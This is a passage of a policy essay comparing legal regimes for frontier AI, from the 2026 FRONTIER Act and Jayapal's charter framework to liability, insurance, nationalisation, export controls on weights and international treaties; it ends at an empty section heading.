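Neither of the two main House bills on frontier models would require approval. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released the 269-page draft for feedback on 4 June, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

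Under the draft, a developer with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $50 million would publish a report on each new model before or at release. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and be audited twice a year. The auditor would need a government licence, but the developer could release a model without one. These duties would expire after three years. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already drawn criticism.

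The FRONTIER Act turns one part of this draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three groups:

- **All of them** publish a report before or at release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
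- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also register, follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It reports at least every six months on whether the company keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

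The FRONTIER Act would treat a model's risk as "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but it can refuse to approve the drug. If an auditor under the Act found a model's risk unacceptable, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to report what it planned to do. The bill itself sets no penalty for declining the corrections, though the Department of Commerce could make some of them mandatory by regulation. Publishing a model's weights would require a new report but not permission.

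The government could stop a model only if the risk was both catastrophic and imminent. The bill defines a catastrophe with the same casualty and damage figures as Anthropic's draft, but it has a longer list of causes that includes chemical and nuclear weapons. An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The auditor refers an imminent risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
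2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
3. The developer may ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary has to show there that adequate evidence supports the order, and must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it by making a new finding each time. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court.

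A model could therefore be suspended for up to 135 days before the first renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate breach could mean ten years in prison. No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could probably still use export controls, as it did against Fable 5, if it relied on a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

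The bill would also bar states from introducing new rules that require a developer to get certification or other approval for a model because of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this provision is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill passed, the federal government would have no approval system for frontier models, and no state could try one.

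LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier models, though divided government makes the outcome uncertain.

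Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to requiring approval. It would have independent auditors verify that a model meets federal safeguards before its release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and could now become its chair. A narrower House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

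### A charter for the company

The founders of a national bank in the United States must get a charter from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, before the bank can open. They apply with a business plan, evidence of capital and the names of the managers. Once the bank is chartered, the agency's examiners inspect it regularly and can restrict what it does. If the bank fails, the agency can close it and appoint a receiver, which usually sells the deposits and loans to another bank.

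A charter covers the whole company, unlike approval before release, which covers one model. A developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research would therefore need a charter, even though it would never need approval to release the model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. She has not yet introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Each charter would need renewal every ten years. The conditions include:

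- The company may own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It may not run a search engine or social network, or own businesses in sectors such as banking and retail.
- Its board includes a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- Executives certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company meets safety and other legal requirements.
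- High-risk systems must prove safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.
- Federal safety inspectors can order an emergency shutdown.

A company could lose its charter for particularly serious misconduct, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Lawmakers would then need something like a bank receiver to keep the weights secure and decide who could have them.

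The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter. The term might cover only companies that train frontier models, or it could include a hospital that adapts a published model to read X-rays or a supermarket chain with a customer chatbot. The supermarket chain might need a vote of Congress because it is worth more than $1 billion. The definition also determines which companies would have to break up. Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Google would probably have to separate its models from its search engine.

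A company's market value is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Market value changes with investors' mood, and a start-up worth $900 million could build the pathogen designer described earlier. Under the framework, a new agency would decide on that start-up's charter, while Congress would vote on the charter of a much less dangerous company with a higher market value.

Having Congress vote on charters could make them political. The closest precedents are the two national banks that Congress chartered for twenty years each, in 1791 and 1816. Congress let the first charter lapse, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second after a bitter political fight. An AI company facing renewal would have a strong reason to please the members whose votes it needed, and a new rival might struggle to get Congress to consider its application. Most national banks now avoid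 this problem because an agency grants their charters under general rules. Jayapal could use the same method for large AI companies and keep most of her other conditions.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework. Common Dreams quotes her comparing AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, which must accept government conditions before they can operate. Her comparison justifies setting conditions for AI companies, but not requiring Congress to vote on each large company.

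### A duty to serve everyone

A public utility is a private or public company that supplies an essential service, such as electricity, under special duties. It has to serve everyone in its area who asks and can pay, without favouring some customers over others. It usually faces little competition, so a regulator sets its prices. Under the traditional American method, the regulator first works out the total revenue the company may collect:

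R = O + r × B

Under rate-of-return regulation, a company can collect enough each year to cover its operating costs, including depreciation and taxes, plus an allowed return on the value of its equipment. Suppose an AI utility had $50 billion of equipment, $20 billion in yearly costs and an allowed return of 8%. It could collect $24 billion a year. If customers used 12 quadrillion tokens that year, the average price would be $2 per million tokens.

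The duty to serve makes sense for a service that people cannot do without. If most businesses came to depend on two or three models, a developer could ruin a company by cutting it off, or favour its own products by charging rivals more. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, have proposed using rules from utility law, including a requirement to treat customers equally, to limit this kind of power in the AI industry.

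The same duty to serve could make a dangerous model easier to get. Electricity companies do not ask what customers plan to do with the power, but a model that can attack computer networks is safer if its owner asks how it will be used and refuses many applicants. Utilities may cut off customers with unsafe wiring, but that exception covers faults in the connection, not harmful use of a working service. Utilities also usually need permission to end a service, which would be a problem if a model had to be shut down within hours.

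A regulator could limit the duty to serve to the safer version of a model. Everyone would have a right to something like Fable, while only approved users could get Mythos. For Mythos, the regulator could still require the developer to publish its conditions for access and accept every applicant that met them, which would prevent it from turning away a qualified competitor. Approval before release would still be needed alongside utility status.

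The pricing formula also gives a utility a reason to build more than it needs, because the utility's profit is a return on its equipment. Governments that worry about the amount of computing power in private hands would be rewarding a company for adding to it.

### Strict liability without a defect

A developer could also keep the right to sell its system but be strictly liable for any harm the system causes. Under ordinary defect liability, an injured person has to show that something was wrong with the product. Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay if the explosion damages a neighbour's house, even if the dynamite wasn't defective and the crew followed every rule.

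American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A court could easily find that chatbots are in common use, but training and running a frontier model is not a common activity, since only a few companies do it. The result may therefore depend on how the court describes the activity.

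A statute could settle the matter. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants one based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. His plan treats systems differently according to their properties and risk:

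- Developers of systems with high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence face strict liability. The most capable and dangerous systems also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development and deployment.
- More limited and controllable systems can qualify for a safe harbour, which protects their developers from strict liability. Oversight is in proportion to the risk.
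- Hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI apply to all systems.

The safe harbour gives developers a financial reason to leave out one of the three properties. A company could sell a very capable general model that acts only when a person approves each step, or an autonomous system that only manages a power grid.

But customers could undo this choice. A model without autonomy can become an agent once someone writes a harness that lets it act repeatedly without approval. The safe harbour should therefore depend on how easily a user could add the missing property. The pathogen designer might also qualify for the safe harbour because it lacks generality. Aguirre's separate risk-based rules could still cover it, but his liability rule probably would not.

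Two bills in Congress take a narrower approach. Crowell & Moring report that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. The bills cover a kind of harm that has already happened, so courts would not have to decide how general or intelligent the agent was.

### Damages for near misses

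Strict liability works badly for disasters too large for the developer to pay for. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe, while it still had money and could still be sued.

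As an illustration, a system might have a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 trillion in harm, and a 1% chance of a near miss that causes $10 million in harm.

- Expected catastrophic harm: 0.000001 × $100 trillion = $100 million a year.
- Punitive damages for each near miss: $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion.
- Expected punitive damages: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

The developer now expects to pay as much as the catastrophic risk costs society. A company worth $500 billion could afford the $10 billion, so the prospect of paying it would influence the company's decisions.

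American courts would find this hard to apply under present law. They usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is 1,000 to one. Legislators might avoid part of this problem with a civil penalty paid to the state, though the Constitution also bars excessive fines.

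The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. If one expert put it at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the award would be either $10 billion or $10 million. Weil's supporters can reply that courts now in effect count this risk as zero, which is probably a worse estimate. A regulator could publish standard figures so that juries did not have to choose between experts.

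### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear cap

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. The law would set a minimum level of cover, perhaps rising with a model's abilities, and a developer would have to prove it was insured before running the model. The insurer would inspect the developer and set the premium. If no insurer would cover the model, the developer could not run it, so insurers would in effect help decide which systems were too dangerous.

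Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In the 1950s, American companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability, and insurers could not offer enough cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act. It now works in three steps for large reactors:

1. The operator buys the largest private policy available, currently $500 million for each site.
2. If the damage exceeds that amount, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion.
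3. Liability stops there. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not committed to any amount.

After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect reactors.

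AI developers could form a similar pool, but there are far fewer of them. If ten developers had to supply $16 billion after an accident, each would owe $1.6 billion. The largest could pay this, but a start-up might go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake.

Critics call the nuclear cap a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it. If AI had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, as in the earlier example, a fund capped at $16 billion would cover only $16 million of the $10 billion in expected annual harm. Defenders of the cap can answer that no company could pay $10 trillion anyway, and that the pool guarantees money for the victims of smaller accidents. That is a fair defence of the pool, but Congress could keep the pool and remove the cap, so that a rich developer would still owe damages beyond what the pool covers.

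The nuclear industry relies on regulation to prevent accidents. Besides insurance, operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor, and inspectors can shut it down. Capping AI developers' liability without a similar regulator would weaken their reason to be careful.

### Who would own, buy, stop and pay

The table compares these arrangements with the FRONTIER Act, which would leave frontier models in ordinary sale.

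| Status | Who owns the system | Who may buy access | Who can stop the system | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits only (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | Anyone the developer accepts | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | The developer, under existing law |
| Approval before release | The developer | Buyers and uses the regulator has approved | The regulator, by refusing or withdrawing approval | The developer, under existing law unless the statute changes it |
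| Charter (Jayapal) | A chartered company that meets the ownership rules | Customers of the chartered company, once any high-risk system has approval | Federal safety inspectors, by ordering a shutdown | The chartered company, under stronger liability rules |
| Public utility | The utility | Everyone who can pay and meets the published conditions | The regulator; the utility usually needs permission to stop | The utility, which may recover some costs through its prices |
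| Strict liability (Aguirre, Weil) | The developer | Anyone the developer accepts, unless other rules apply | The developer, or a court that grants an order | The developer, without proof of a defect or carelessness; under Weil's plan, also for near misses |
| Compulsory insurance with a cap (Price–Anderson) | The insured developer | Anyone the developer accepts, unless other rules apply | The licensing regulator; insurers can also refuse cover | The insurer, then all developers in the pool, then the victims or the public |

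## State ownership, weapons controls and international custody

Licences, charters and liability rules leave AI systems in private hands. A government could instead own the most powerful systems, control them as weapons or place them under an international body. The United States has owned nuclear material and controlled encryption as a weapon, and in 1946 it proposed placing atomic energy under an international body.

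### Nuclear material as state property

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Private owners were entitled to "just compensation". The Commission could let them keep the material, but the government legally owned it. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could run these plants under contract, as General Electric did at Hanford in Washington State.

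When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, nobody knew how atomic energy would change society, and Congress declared that the effects of civilian use "cannot now be determined". A law on transformative AI would face the same uncertainty, but no test of an AI model is as clear as the physical test Congress could rely on. The Atomic Energy Commission could designate a new material as fissionable if a nuclear chain reaction in it could release substantial energy, and then had to pay the owners for it.

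The Act allowed civilian use. The Commission supplied material to researchers and hospitals in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to recall it from anyone who handled it unsafely. Commercial use needed a licence. Before the Commission could license a new kind of use, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days to consider the report. If a licence might help create a monopoly, the Commission had to refuse it or attach conditions.

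Information about nuclear weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power was secret "restricted data" unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. Congress also revoked patents that were useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, again with compensation. A similar secrecy rule for AI would cover training methods as well as weights, and would be hard to enforce once the methods had spread. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar information.

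Nearly every power reactor makes some plutonium as it runs, so the 1946 Act in effect kept companies from owning one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, but not the fuel. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the government kept title to all such material that licensed facilities used or produced, until Congress repealed the rule in 1964.

In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that compulsory government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) let companies own reactor fuel but left the Atomic Energy Commission's power to regulate it intact, so they still needed permission to hold it.

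The government therefore owned the material for 18 years but never stopped controlling it. This is a reason to doubt that a government must own AI systems to keep them safe, since licensing possession of the weights might achieve much the same purpose. Ownership was also unusually easy to impose in 1946 because the army's Manhattan Project had paid for the bomb. The government already had most of the material and owed private owners little, whereas private companies built today's leading AI models.

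### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States also proposed to give up national control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, endorsed a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would have had a worldwide monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. It would also have owned all fissile material, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant.

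The planners did not think inspectors could police nationally owned plants. A country could claim that a plant was for electricity while preparing to make bombs, and inspectors would have to judge the country's intentions. If only the Authority could operate such plants, a plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chief negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and talks on how to verify it afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on the American plan on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

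The Department of Energy's history says that the Soviet side never showed any intent to negotiate seriously. That fits the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put more weight on obstacles that sincere negotiators would also have faced:

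- **The order of the steps.** The Soviet Union would first have had to open its uranium resources to a survey, while the United States kept its bombs. The Americans could then have withdrawn with valuable information and given up nothing.
- **Inspection as a threat.** Checks thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets to a rival.
- **Weak American support.** Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe, and expected to be the only ones to have it for years. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

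The dispute over the veto may have mattered less than Baruch thought. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until 1996, US law classed much of it as a munition, on the same list as missiles. Companies could sell it freely as a commercial product within the United States, but they needed permission under the arms export rules to sell it abroad.

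President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the list of commercial goods in the White House memorandum *Encryption Export Policy* (1996). His reasons were that people increasingly used encryption for legitimate privacy, that American companies needed the market, and that the Commerce Department could protect national security with its own controls. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the munitions list. The Commerce Department carried out the transfer in a rule published on 30 December 1996, according to *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

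Exporters still needed a licence at first, and officials reviewed each product. The government relaxed these rules considerably in 2000. The memorandum also required encryption products to return to the munitions list, where the law allowed, if a later export control law proved too weak for them.

Two of Clinton's instructions are directly relevant to model weights. He told officials to treat source code, the text that programmers write, as a product rather than information, because a computer can easily turn it into a working program. He also classed posting code on the internet as an export unless the poster took adequate precautions against transfer abroad. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the limits on source code violated freedom of speech, but the court withdrew the decision before it became final. The government would have a somewhat stronger case for restricting model weights,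 because people do not read a model's billions of weights the way programmers read source code.

Nuclear material and encryption both became more commercial once they had many peaceful users and the government trusted lighter controls. The 1946 Act had earlier made nuclear material less commercial, and Clinton kept the option of doing the same to encryption. A statute on AI could likewise include a procedure for moving models into and out of commercial status, so that officials would not have to keep a model under weapons controls after equally capable ones had become common.

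### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the first US export controls on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The rule covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives the initial threshold as 10^26 operations of training compute.

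Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains how the control worked. Nobody could export the weights to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies could store them, and only in data centres with strict security. Published weights were exempt.

The exemption made the control easy to avoid. A developer that might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could publish them to the whole world, including China, without one. Clinton's encryption policy had avoided this problem by treating publication as export. The exemption may have made little difference to a company like OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to keep its best weights secret.

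The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, calling it "overly complex" and bad for innovation. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials were told not to enforce it. But the government took another 18 months to formally repeal it. In May 2026 the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the rule was still legally in effect, after the Government Accountability Office found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that should have been submitted to Congress.

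The successor rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It removes the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and focuses on computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" in the administration's broad sense, so the term covers ordinary AI chips as well as machines for artificial superintelligence.

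Suppose a Chinese company rents a large number of American chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The chips never enter China, and the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Under the new rule, supplying chips to that data centre requires a licence if it provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that supplying advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries now requires a licence regardless of who uses them, with an exception for some US-owned companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to restrict it. A court may have to decide whether the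 bureau has that power.

The United States controls the machines that run advanced models, but no longer has a general licensing rule for the models' weights. It can still act against a particular model, as it did when it stopped Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026. Rules on specific buyers and on weapons programmes may also cover some transfers of weights.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US government tried to change the terms on which it bought a commercial model. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. It argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should set limits on the armed forces.

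In late February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a few days to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could bar defence contractors from using its models in their military work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth was treating the model as essential to national security and the company as a danger to it.

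Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the supply chain label, which the government had previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI meanwhile reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it heard the case.

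The government did not use the Defense Production Act, so no court decided how far it reaches. The act clearly lets officials put the army ahead of other customers. It is much less clear that they could use it to make a developer retrain a model or drop a limit from its contract. If they could, the government would decide what a privately owned model did, which would come close to state control without a law transferring ownership.

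The dispute also shows why it matters to have more than one supplier. Anthropic could refuse, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic did not permanently lose access to public sector customers either, since it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public sector security teams in November.

### Full and partial nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would lead the development of AGI, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. His argument has three main parts. Superintelligence would decide wars, so a government could not leave it to private owners. Only the state could protect the model weights from Chinese spies. A chain of command under the constitution would be safer than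 a chief executive who answered to almost nobody.

He imagined the leading developers agreeing to join a government programme, rather than the government seizing the companies. Their relationship would be more like the one between the Pentagon and an aircraft manufacturer. Nuclear plants ran in much the same way after 1946, when the state owned them and companies operated them. Civilian products would come later, as nuclear power came after the bomb.

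Congress has not authorised anything like this. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would only have the Department of Energy study nationalisation as one option. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the department would send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days, and its programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Presidents cannot easily seize private companies without Congress's approval. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to return them because no law had authorised the seizure.

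Partial nationalisation would leave the company in private hands and give the state selected rights. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, called such a mixture "soft nationalization" in 2024. The rights can differ widely. In 2025, the US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel's shares, but no board seat. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel that same year, the government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

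If the government held a tenth of the shares in an AI developer, the public would receive some of the profits but have almost no control over a dangerous model. A golden share could give the government that control, though little income. It might require the company to get government consent before publishing its model weights, selling them or merging with a foreign buyer. But it would apply only to that company, so a rival that had not made such a deal could do all three without consent.

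### Compensation for seized models

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally award the market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In a 1984 case involving the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Secret model weights would probably qualify.

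A model can be copied, so the government could take it in several ways. If the weights would sell for $200 billion, the bill might differ greatly:

- The government takes every copy. The developer loses the whole asset and can claim about $200 billion.
- The government takes one copy for its own use. The developer can keep selling access, so its loss is much smaller, perhaps only the fees the government would have paid.
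- The government leaves the weights with the developer but forbids their sale. Courts then weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule, and the developer may get nothing.

The third option, prohibiting or restricting a system, is the cheapest, which gives a government a financial reason to choose it over buying the system. Courts have long allowed states to ban harmful products without paying the owners. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas ban on alcohol that left a brewery nearly worthless. A developer would have a much stronger claim to compensation if the government banned private use of its model and then used the model itself.

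Paying market value may also overcompensate the owners. In the earlier liability example, the developer would bear only $0.5 billion of the $10 billion in harm expected each year. Investors would ignore the other $9.5 billion when pricing the company, so the public would pay the owners for profits that depended on leaving the risk to others. A legislature could reduce this problem by introducing full liability or compulsory insurance well before any purchase, so that the price reflected the harm.

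### A multinational laboratory

Some researchers want several governments to own the most powerful systems together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and member states would share the benefits. Everyone else would be subject to a limit on training compute.

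The monopoly serves the same purpose here as in Acheson's plan, because it would make any large training run outside the laboratory a violation, whatever the run was for. A shared laboratory without a monopoly would let private developers carry on as before. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often compare such proposals to, does not stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. A "CERN for AI" could give smaller countries access to good models, but it would also add one more competitor to the race.

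International ownership of dangerous material already exists in Europe. Under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, Euratom owns the special fissile material in its member states' civilian programmes. Companies and states that lawfully hold the material have an unlimited right to use it. This arrangement has lasted for more than six decades, but it leaves out military material, and its founding members were allies. An AI laboratory that included the United States and China would cover military technology, and its members would not all be allies.

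### A jointly owned company

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, offers a less demanding model. The United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded it in 1964. Each member invested money and received votes roughly in proportion. The American member, a private company called Comsat that Congress had chartered, began with a share of about 61%, which fell as more countries joined. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

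Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, suggested in 2025 that countries could develop AGI in a similar way. The leading country would keep the largest share, so it would give up less than the United States would have under the Baruch Plan. Other countries would get a say, a share of the income and a reason not to start rival projects. Companies could also take part, as Comsat did.

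The comparison with Intelsat is limited because a satellite network becomes more useful to each member when others connect to it, whereas a military advantage from AI shrinks when others share it. A lead member with more than half of the votes might also overrule the rest. To prevent this, Intelsat's early rules required some other members to support important decisions, and an AI body could use the same rule for releasing a model or passing on its weights.

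### The common heritage of mankind

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the deep seabed beyond national waters is the "common heritage of mankind", and no country may claim it. An international authority grants contracts to explore it and is supposed to share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. If the most powerful AI had this status, no state or company could own it, and an international body would license its use for everyone's benefit.

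Treating AI as common heritage, as the Law of the Sea convention treats the deep seabed, would give a say to countries that have no AI industry but would bear many of the risks. The other international proposals mostly leave those countries aside. But nobody had built the seabed or owned it when the convention was drafted, whereas investors paid for AI models, so declaring a model common heritage would also expropriate its owners. The United States never joined the convention, partly because it disliked the original mining rules, and in 2025 it began preparing to license seabed mining on its own. A country that led in AI would have much more to lose by accepting common heritage status for AI than the United States would have had by accepting it for the seabed.

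### A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply in one country. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would prohibit superintelligence internationally until it could be developed safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The draft relies on training compute:

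| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP in total, or above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed under monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Outside the monitoring rules |

The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Those laws require developers to write reports, whereas the treaty would forbid training above its limit. The ban would cover many models far short of superintelligence, because the drafters want a wide margin of safety. People could keep using existing models that are considered safe, so these would remain commercial products while their successors would be banned.

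Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, a type common in AI data centres, and keep it in monitored facilities. The threshold is this low so that a hidden cluster below it could not quickly break the main limit of 10^24 operations. Sixteen chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about five years to reach that limit, though they could reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days.

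Better training methods would make these thresholds less effective, as they do other compute thresholds. If methods improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, 10^24 operations would achieve in four years what now takes 8 × 10^25. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make superintelligence easier to build. This would revive something like the restricted data rules of 1946, but for a science that thousands of people in dozens of countries already know.

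The treaty combines a ban with inspection from the start, unlike Gromyko's proposal, but it still faces the other problems that Zaidi and Dafoe describe. Armies also use large data centres, and inspectors with enough access to rule out secret training might learn what else a rival was running. A country that was ahead would give up more than one that was behind. More nuclear weapons add little security once a country can reliably strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. The treaty's drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The US–China talks on AI that began in 2026 are far more modest.

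### Control in too few hands

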